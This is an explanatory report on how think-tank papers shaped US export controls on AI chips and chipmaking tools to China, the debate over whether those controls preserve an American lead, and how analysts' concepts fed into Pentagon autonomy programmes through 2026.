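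*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a broader CSET report that Tarun Chhabra co-wrote that February, made ten proposals for working with allies on AI. The third was to "exploit hardware chokepoints" to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. In August Ben Buchanan, also of CSET, made the strategic case in *Foreign Affairs*, where he called advanced compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations." According to WIRED, he also warned that the United States was probably running out of time to use it. CSET's one-page summary of the plan, *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, recommended barring exports of chipmaking tools to China but restricting chip exports only for dangerous users.

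The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) took up the idea in its final report of March 2021. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse by default to license sales to China of lithography machines able to make chips at 16 nanometres and below. (Smaller nanometre figures label more advanced generations of chips.) The commission thought controls on AI algorithms would fail because the algorithms were already widely available. It also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably do "substantial damage" to the American industry. For high-end AI chips, it wanted only a ban on sales for mass surveillance and a requirement to report sales to China.

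### From authors to officials

Matheny, who had directed CSET and sat on the commission, joined the White House in 2021 in a post shared by its science office and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology. Khan and Buchanan also took White House jobs, and Chris McGuire, the commission's research director, joined Chhabra's team. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the group had instructions to start work on tool controls as early as the transition before Biden took office.

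In June 2021 a White House review of supply chains publicly endorsed part of the idea by recommending controls on chipmaking tools, as Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Recommended by White House* (2021) reported. By that summer, according to the Carnegie history, the NSC staff had privately settled on a broader approach in an internal strategy paper, which a cabinet-level committee approved, and they had an initial plan for the controls by the end of the year. The plan came to cover AI chips as well as tools.

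Officials gave WIRED different reasons for cutting off the chips. Some had AGI in mind, or feared that a powerful system would help its owner build better ones. Others worried about automated hacking, propaganda or biological weapons. Still others cited reports, which had little to do with AI, that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that the military then used to develop hypersonic missiles. The NSC staff also assumed that AI capability rises steeply with computing power, and that a small early restriction would therefore have a large effect later.

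The Treasury's leaders, Janet Yellen and Wally Adeyemo, objected because they thought China would catch up anyway and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was inclined to agree. Khan and Flynn had taken a similar position in 2020 in favour of selling chips to China, but Khan was now helping to design a policy that went against it.

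The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes export rules, so the NSC needed its cooperation. Alan Estevez, a former Pentagon official, took over the bureau in spring 2022. Chhabra and Matheny soon told him over breakfast that they were planning something big. Estevez recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did. "Tarun and I argued all the time," he told WIRED, but he and Chhabra agreed that China should face limits.

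Biden sided with the NSC. The Wire dates his approval to early 2022 and mentions slow talks with Japan and the Netherlands, while Carnegie blames the delay on industry lobbying and disputes between departments. In both accounts, the trigger came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises around the island. One official told Carnegie that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Later that month the government told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China.

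### What the rule restricted

The rule of 7 October 2022 had several parts:

- **AI chips.** Exporters needed a licence to sell the most powerful chips to any buyer in China, and the government would normally refuse.
- **Supercomputers.** The rule also covered chips and other parts for very large Chinese computing installations.
- **Chipmaking tools.** Sellers needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or comparably advanced memory chips.
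- **People.** American citizens and residents needed permission to help such factories.
- **Foreign-made goods.** The limits on chips and supercomputers also applied to some products made abroad with American technology.

The rule covered chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, which regulators calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which they included because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The A100 reached both, since it performs 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and can exchange 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could therefore make a legal version for China by slowing the connection without reducing the processing speed.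 It did this with the A800 and later with the H800, which DeepSeek used.

The part on foreign-made goods relied on the foreign direct product rule, under which the US government claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology. Without the rule, Chinese companies could have ordered similar chips from factories in Taiwan. Estevez told WIRED that the government had come to use it "like candy".

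### The persuasion of Japan and the Netherlands

The AI commission most wanted to deny China the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese companies make these machines. American companies do not, though they make other essential tools. If the United States alone stopped selling, its companies would lose customers and Chinese factories could still buy much of what they needed from other countries.

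Dutch and Japanese officials were reluctant, and the administration went ahead without them. Estevez said at the time that acting alone was "a down payment" to show the allies that the United States would accept losses of its own. In January 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, hosted officials from both countries at Blair House, the government's guest house in Washington. By the end of the month, both countries had agreed to impose parallel controls.

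Estevez gives the analysts' argument much of the credit, telling WIRED that American officials had pitched AI to both governments as the future and that "they bought that". Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire that Japan did want to keep military AI out of China's hands, but also that its government could accept lost sales and "cannot accept conflict with the United States". Estevez was describing his own government's pitch as a success, and Suzuki's account also fits what came next. The American rules remained stricter, and Raimondo spent much of 2023 and 2024 pressing both countries to do more. Ball (2025), a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI plan, told Congress that the lack of agreement with allies was still the main weakness of the tool controls, and gave older lithography machines as the best example. The commission had asked in 2021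 for a joint ban on those machines.

### Did the papers change the policy?

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire that CSET and the AI commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through the options. The timing is consistent with this for most of the policy, since CSET's papers came out before Biden's team began work. The commission's final report came out after the team had started, so it can't have prompted the work, although Matheny and McGuire knew the report's contents well before publication.

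The most important machines, those for extreme ultraviolet lithography, are an exception. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. According to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship them to China lapse in 2019 after American diplomatic pressure. Khan and Flynn, who published their proposal after that decision, called it "a commendable start to our suggested approach".

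The match between the proposals and the policy is close for tools and poor for chips:

| | CSET, 2020 | AI commission, 2021 | Policy of 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Deny lithography machines for chips at 45 nanometres and below, and other key tools | Deny lithography machines for chips at 16 nanometres and below | Deny tools to factories working at 16 or 14 nanometres and below |
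| AI chips | Keep selling to peaceful commercial buyers | Keep selling, with reporting and a ban on use in mass surveillance | Deny the best chips to every buyer in China |
| Allies | Act with Japan and the Netherlands | Act with Japan and the Netherlands | Act alone, then win partial agreement |
| Aim | Keep China dependent on imported chips | Stay two generations ahead | Keep "as large of a lead as possible" |

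The ban on AI chips did the most immediate damage to Chinese developers, and the 2020 papers and the commission had both advised against anything so broad. Later CSET research does support the ban. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 97 AI chips that the Chinese military had bought through suppliers and found that probably none would have needed an export licence. None of the seven suppliers it identified was on an American blacklist. A rule aimed only at military buyers will fail if the army can buy through companies that nobody is watching. But CSET published this in June 2022, months after the NSC had drawn up its plan, so it could have helped officials defend the chip ban but not devise it.

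It is unclear whether the chip export controls would have happened without CSET, but the first Trump administration had already shown how broadly the law could be applied. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop factories abroad from making advanced chips for Huawei. That December it blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and set a presumption against licensing tools needed only for chips at 10 nanometres and below. McGuire told The Wire that the commission's researchers had noticed the chokepoint, and that the Trump administration "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it.

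CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, written while Mark Esper was defence secretary, also identified chipmaking equipment as the best target for slowing a rival's AI. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) called for a new approach to high-end technology exports in the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper. But CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) warned that export controls were becoming less useful because the United States no longer dominated technology as it once had.

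Even if CSET had never opened, Biden would probably have inherited the Huawei and SMIC restrictions and added to them. The reports about hypersonic missiles and the Pentagon's worries about Chinese military progress were reasons to act that did not depend on any theory about AI. He would most likely have blacklisted more individual companies, which leaves others free to buy. CSET's research instead proposed controls that covered the whole country and targeted the machines China was least able to replace. The papers seem to have made the controls on chipmaking tools broader and better targeted, and may have brought them about earlier.

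The people who wrote these papers probably had more effect as officials than through their writing. The chip ban faced opposition from the Treasury, doubts at Commerce and what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign" by companies such as Nvidia. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill were central to getting it through. A different senior director might have accepted a compromise, such as restricting tools but not chips. But Biden's team chose these people knowing what they had written, and the president told aides to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. If the administration already wanted a hard policy, it could have found other people to write one.

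This account rests largely on the memories of people who have reason to claim credit. The Carnegie history warns of "perhaps self-aggrandizements" by its interviewees, and it thanks Chhabra and McGuire for their help. Both also appear in the accounts by WIRED and The Wire, so the three are less independent than they look. The internal strategy paper of 2021 would be better evidence. The case for influence would be much stronger if that paper copied CSET's list of tools, or if earlier drafts by career officials had proposed only more blacklisting.

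### Other ways in

Few analysts get to carry out their own proposals. Most have to reach officials and legislators from outside government, and the usual ways of doing so differ in how much they can change policy.

Congressional testimony puts an analyst's proposals on the record, but the committee has already chosen the subject. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) urged a House subcommittee to strengthen the tool controls he had helped develop. The hearing was about "export control loopholes", so the members who called it presumably already believed loopholes existed. A witness at such a hearing is more likely to affect the details of a bill than the decision to write one.

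Private briefings can reach officials before they have made up their minds, but they leave little trace. According to the Carnegie Endowment, NSC staff used "informal channels" to leading AI laboratories while assessing the risks of selling chips to China. Carnegie does not name the laboratories or report what they advised. These exchanges may have shaped the chip ban more than any published paper did, but outsiders cannot tell without records.

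The influence of model legislation is the easiest to check, because a reader can compare the proposal with the law. In its blueprint, the commission proposed to Congress a foreign investment bill that would name China and Russia among the "countries of special concern" and make investors from those countries disclose even minority stakes in sensitive American technology companies. If a statute used the same definitions, that would be good evidence that legislators had used the commission's work, though they might have wanted such a law anyway.

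At think tank events, influence often runs from officials to the think tanks, as officials announce what they have already decided. Sullivan gave the clearest public statement of the new policy on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule came out. He said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. The host was the Special Competitive Studies Project, led by Schmidt and Bajraktari. Their commission had recommended a two-generation lead 18 months earlier.

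## Whether denying chips preserves a lead

The October 2022 rule was based on the expectation that China could not soon replace what the United States refused to sell. Four years later, analysts who want the United States to stay ahead of China still disagree about whether the rule is working, and American officials have loosened and tightened the policy several times.

### The chokepoint argument

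Supporters of denial argue that advanced AI needs very large numbers of advanced chips, and that only a few companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries, can make those chips or the machines that print them. They conclude that governments with authority over these companies can slow a rival by forbidding them to sell to it.

Feith (2026), a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council who now works at the conservative Hudson Institute, made this case to the Senate banking committee in June. Feith testified that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith also cited an estimate that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2 percent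 as much. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint.

A ban on chip sales works only while China can't make good chips itself, so McGuire considers chipmaking machines the more important target. These machines account for 70 to 80 percent of the cost of an advanced factory, and five companies hold at least 80 percent of the market. McGuire told Congress that a factory with only Chinese machines could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation that went on sale in 2004. ASML's chief executive has estimated that China needs 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines.

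All this is an argument for delaying China's progress. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and how the United States uses the time.

### Costs and leaks

Critics object that denial pushes China to make its own chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, uses Huawei as its main example. The company seemed finished when the first Trump administration cut off its American supplies in 2019, but by 2024 it was selling phones with advanced Chinese-made chips. The paper concludes that controls are "at best a short-term palliative". Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it would have tried to do the same with chips anyway. That is good evidence that Beijing would have tried without the controls,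 but it doesn't show that they had no effect. The chip ban also led customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia to buy from Huawei.

Denying chips to China costs American companies sales, and with them some of the money they spend on research. The loss is smaller if a company can sell the same chips to someone else. Howell, a trade lawyer who specialises in semiconductors, argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that Nvidia's H200 and its newer Vera Rubin chips need different production processes, packaging and memory, so H200 sales to China would not take chips from American buyers. If so, blocking those sales reduces Nvidia's total sales. Feith answers that market share in China is the wrong measure, because Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models and compete with American cloud services. American toolmakers have a stronger complaint. According to McGuire, they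 had to give up business at several advanced Chinese factories, and Dutch and Japanese firms have taken it over.

Smuggling weakens the ban even if Washington doesn't loosen it. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI compute. Without those chips, an American advantage of seven to one would have been more than ten to one. Feith also treats the smuggling as a sign that the controls are having an effect. It shows that chips are scarce in China, but not how much the shortage slows Chinese developers.

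Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in exports to China. Some of the gap has an innocent explanation, because China counts goods by where they were made, Taiwan counts them by where they went first, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which makes sense only if many of them contained AI chips.

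Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. Export law traditionally covers goods that cross a border, so a Beijing company could legally train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. In *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that an American agency had begun mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3.

Other critics think compute matters less than the policy assumes. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that better software can substitute for hardware, as many people concluded from DeepSeek's R1, and that the debate has moved from whether controls can contain China to "for how long" they can delay it. Defenders of the controls can answer that a method that gets more out of 2,000 chips also gets more out of 100,000. But the results so far partly support the critics, since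 the United States has seven times as much compute as China and its models are only seven or eight months ahead.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's controls kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell think the controls largely succeeded, but that China is a harder case because American trade with the Soviet Union was mostly grain, and the restricted technologies were bulky and slow to change.

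### The case for selling to China

David Sacks and Nvidia accept the aim of beating China, but they argue that America wins when the whole world, China included, runs on American hardware. In their view, developers who buy Nvidia's chips write software for them, so switching later is expensive, and Huawei loses the customers and income it needs to improve. Khan and Flynn made a similar argument in 2020.

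Most security think tanks disagree. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator told a House committee that selling China the best AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Scissors (2026) argues in *US-China*, an AEI commentary, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others "utterly fail to grasp" Xi Jinping's determination to make China less dependent on the world.

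The two camps share a frame but reach opposite policies because they measure the lead differently. Supporters of denial look at compute and the quality of models, while Sacks and Nvidia look at market share. The two measures can conflict even outside China. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026, with Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen) reports that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American chips are therefore helping Chinese models win users. That is a problem for Nvidia's position and for the compromise in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (Fedasiuk 2026), which is to export American compute to everyone except China.

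The idea that China's dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage also has a problem. The leverage is useful only if the United States would one day threaten to cut China off. Carrying out that threat would mean denying chips later instead of now, and by then China might have bought enough to get through the cutoff.

### The diffusion rule, the H20 and the H200

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by tier of country, and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

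The withdrawal seems to have opened a gap by accident. The Biden administration had made an older ban on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries part of the new rule. Feith explains that once Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's best chips at the time. The hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) complains that for more than a year Chinese firms could buy high-end components without a licence. Commerce clarified on 31 May 2026 that such sales required one.

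Policy on direct sales changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that in December Trump approved sales of the far more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called the H200 "suboptimal" and said Nvidia's best chips would stay off limits. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, accused Trump of using export controls to bargain in trade talks. Both remarks appear in The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

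The January 2026 rule capped H200 shipments to China at half of the chip's American sales. According to Lawfare, that would still have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what its own factories were likely to make that year. But Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold none by late February, according to an enforcement official who spoke to Congress. Chinese customs officials had said in January that the chips were "not permitted" to enter. Beijing later let a handful of firms import some, while steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

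The argument for selling chips to China got an unusually direct test when Washington offered good ones and Beijing mostly turned them down. The refusal suggests that Beijing will give up a lot to avoid dependence, but Feith gives other possible reasons. Some officials may have been holding out for Blackwells, and some companies may already have had better chips through smuggling or renting. If so, Chinese developers still want American hardware, as Nvidia says they do.

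### Megaspeed and the rule on remote access

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed and whom some reports described as a suspected intelligence asset. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. By 1 December he had returned to the job and told lawmakers that he did not believe she was a spy, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

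The scandal became a fight inside the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, then issued a rule on remote access but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it (BIS, 2026). The Treasury's leaders had opposed the chip ban in 2022. Analysts had been asking for a remote-access rule for years, and the House had already passed a bill on it, so the scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than the idea for it.

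The rule took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure behind the 2022 rule, or about 2,400 A100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 score roughly 15,800 each, or 32 million together, nearly three times the threshold.

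The rule counts the combined compute of "linked data centers", so operators can't avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the sale also needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except to companies headquartered in the United States, and formally repeals the diffusion rule.

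Whether denying chips works depends heavily on what sellers and data centres find out about their customers. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a determined buyer can deceive even a sophisticated supplier. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

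### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's projections compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the first scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute in return for other concessions, and the American lead shrinks from seven times in 2027 to either five or three times by 2030. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its export controls and withdraws the H200 licences, and the lead either grows from 12 times to 17 or shrinks to five.

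The assumption that splits each 2030 result in two is how fast China expands its own chip production. Its effect is easier to see if the ratios are turned into amounts. Suppose, as a simplification, that the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 in every case. China then has:

| American policy | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | 20 | 33 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 |

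Fast growth adds 14 units to China's supply under strict enforcement and 13 under lenient rules. Switching from strict to lenient rules adds about the same amount at either rate of growth. Fast growth changes the ratio more under strict enforcement because China starts with less. Adding 14 units to a supply of six more than triples it, while adding 13 to a supply of 20 increases it by only about two-thirds.

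The answer also depends on which year matters most. Strict enforcement gives the United States a much larger lead in 2027, before new Chinese factories can make much difference, so anyone who expects recursive self-improvement by then has a strong reason to favor enforcing the rules now. If progress is slower, 2030 matters more, and by then Chinese production could undo most of the benefit.

Opponents of tighter controls say that denying China chips speeds up Chinese production. If they are right, tighter and looser controls could lead to the same gap in 2030, and enforcement would only widen the American lead until then. Beijing's response to the H200 makes that outcome less likely, since China promoted its own chips even when it could buy American ones. Rented compute has one advantage for Washington over exported chips: an American cloud company can switch it off.

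Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's technology advisers gain and lose influence.

### Where the think tanks divide

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants a countrywide ban on selling China any machine capable of advanced production. He would also apply American law to Dutch and Japanese exports until those governments match the ban. Scissors and Wong (2026) of AEI argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

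Wessner of CSIS is more doubtful, arguing in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Wessner would combine narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) compares the Chinese market to Tolkien's ring, which Huang could hardly take off once he had put it on. The comparison reverses Nvidia's argument by making the American seller the dependent party.

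Analysts disagree less about controls on chipmaking equipment than about controls on chips. Even Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell accept that equipment controls could work, because the machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain. Rhodium's results differ depending on production growth, and equipment controls are the best way to influence it. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the second most advanced kind, running without ASML's engineers. Yet when McGuire testified in November 2025, the Netherlands and Japan still largely allowed their companies to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories. The MATCH Act, a bill before the Senate, would press both governments to adopt the American restrictions.

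## How the frame enters military planning

Analysts have been shaping the Pentagon's AI programmes, which aim to speed up American forces, for longer than they have been shaping the export controls meant to slow China down. The usual route from report to programme begins when an analyst publishes a concept paper describing a new way of fighting. Officers then try the concept in a war game, or a commission endorses it. Congress writes it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The Pentagon then opens an office to carry it out, and the office requests funding, which Congress must provide in a separate law.

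AI proposals do unusually well in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills Congress must pass every year and counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of the NDAA. A proposal that can be presented as defence policy therefore has an easier path than one about privacy or jobs, which gives those proposing it a reason to mention China.

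### Robert Work and the Third Offset

After 27 years in the Marine Corps, Robert Work joined a think tank that had helped the Pentagon develop a series of war games called "Future Warfare 20XX" in the late 1990s. The games tested new weapons against an enemy "modeled on a rising China", according to the RAND study *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021). Work later served as the Navy's second-ranking civilian and took over the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2013.

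*20YY*, published in January 2014, predicted a kind of warfare in which unmanned and autonomous systems would play central roles (Work and Brimley 2014). The "YY" stood for an unspecified year. Work and Brimley based this prediction on four trends. Guided weapons were spreading, so the United States would lose its near-monopoly on them. Troops and crewed vehicles were becoming too expensive to keep in large numbers. Commercial progress in computing and robotics was making unmanned systems cheaper and more capable. As those systems spread, numbers would again matter in battle. The paper's summary mentions "the geopolitics of rising powers" but does not name China.

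Work returned to the Pentagon that May as deputy secretary of defense and called his programme the Third Offset Strategy. An offset uses technology to make up for a rival's strengths. Work said the United States had offset Soviet strengths with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and guided weapons from the 1970s. He said AI and autonomy would now counter the Chinese and Russian missiles that could keep American forces out of a region.

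The 2014 paper, which CNAS later called the strategy's "intellectual foundation", was only one of its sources. The paper supplied the technology, but Work told RAND's researchers that he took the idea of offsets from a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had led work on stealth aircraft. Work used the history he got from Kaminski to promote the strategy. The video of the talk is dated 22 January 2014, the same day CNAS released the paper.

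Work also created a fund for war games, which gave some preference to games that matched the strategy's priorities. A former aide told Gentile and colleagues that Work expected players to discover the need for new technology. This may be a good way to persuade officers, but it is a poor test of the technology because the game's designers decide what it can do.

By late 2015 the idea had reached Congress and the budget. That November, the director of the CNAS project on robotic war testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee (Scharre, 2015, *Future of Warfare*). A month later, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work told a CNAS audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations in the 2017 budget (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). The money would fund tests of five uses of AI and autonomy, including machines that react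 to attacks faster than people can and teams of soldiers and unmanned vehicles. Work admitted that the Pentagon's scientific advisers believed AI had reached a turning point but could not prove it.

The Third Offset label faded after Work left in 2017, but the 2018 defence strategy adopted many of its ideas. Kathryn Harris, a former official who worked on it, draws "a direct line" from a panel Work had created to the Joint AI Center, which the Pentagon opened in 2018. Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset probably contributed a good deal to the Pentagon's turn towards great-power competition, but may not have been its direct cause. Their evidence comes largely from Work and his colleagues, who have an interest in remembering the Third Offset as a success.

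### What the AI commission got into law

Work then became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, had helped him plan the Third Offset, and both knew how the Pentagon's calendar worked. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) says the commission would release proposals quarterly, partly because of that year's authorisation act and budget deadlines. The commission planned to spend the six months after its final report helping officials and legislators carry out its proposals, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

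The commission wanted the country to be "AI-ready by 2025", according to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, and urged the government to field AI systems immediately. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but asked the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) notes that several of the commission's interim recommendations, especially on recruiting and training AI staff, entered the 2021 act. Two members of the House Armed Services Committee then secured nearly a dozen amendments to the 2022 bill that came directly from the commission's work, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. Stanford HAI's summary of the final 2022 act says it also required the Pentagon to report whether it would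 adopt each recommendation, with a plan for those it accepted and a reason for those it did not.

There is no reliable count of how many proposals became law. A newsletter item, *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), says that the recommendations were in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone, which cannot be right because Congress passed fewer than a hundred laws that year. The figure may refer to separate provisions. The House committee's count of a dozen doesn't show how many became law either, because it covers amendments to a bill the Senate had not yet acted on.

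### Replicator and the 2026 strategy

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Joint AI Center into a larger Chief Digital and AI Office. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks presented it as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The 2014 paper had made the same argument about numbers without tying it to one country. By the August 2025 deadline Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands, and the work passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

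In July 2026 the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put a single manager in charge of unmanned systems. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026), the job covers all unmanned ground vehicles, all small unmanned aircraft and almost all unmanned sea vehicles, and the aim is to keep pace with adversaries' drone programmes.

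Hegseth's order that "speed wins" comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued to its senior leaders on 9 January 2026. The strategy sets up seven projects, each with a single leader and six months to produce a first demonstration. One develops tactics for fighting with and against AI. Another builds AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a third gives three million staff access to commercial models. Suppliers must be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

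The unclassified text never mentions China. It justifies haste on the grounds that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". This reasoning is odd, because if the race has no end in sight, a military has time to spend some weeks testing its equipment.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands direct forces from several services, and this one would also have some of the powers of a service. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component of the new command.

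Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command before Congress had passed a law for it, reversing the usual order. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for talks with Congress by the end of the year, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but if none comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news report citing The Wall Street Journal.

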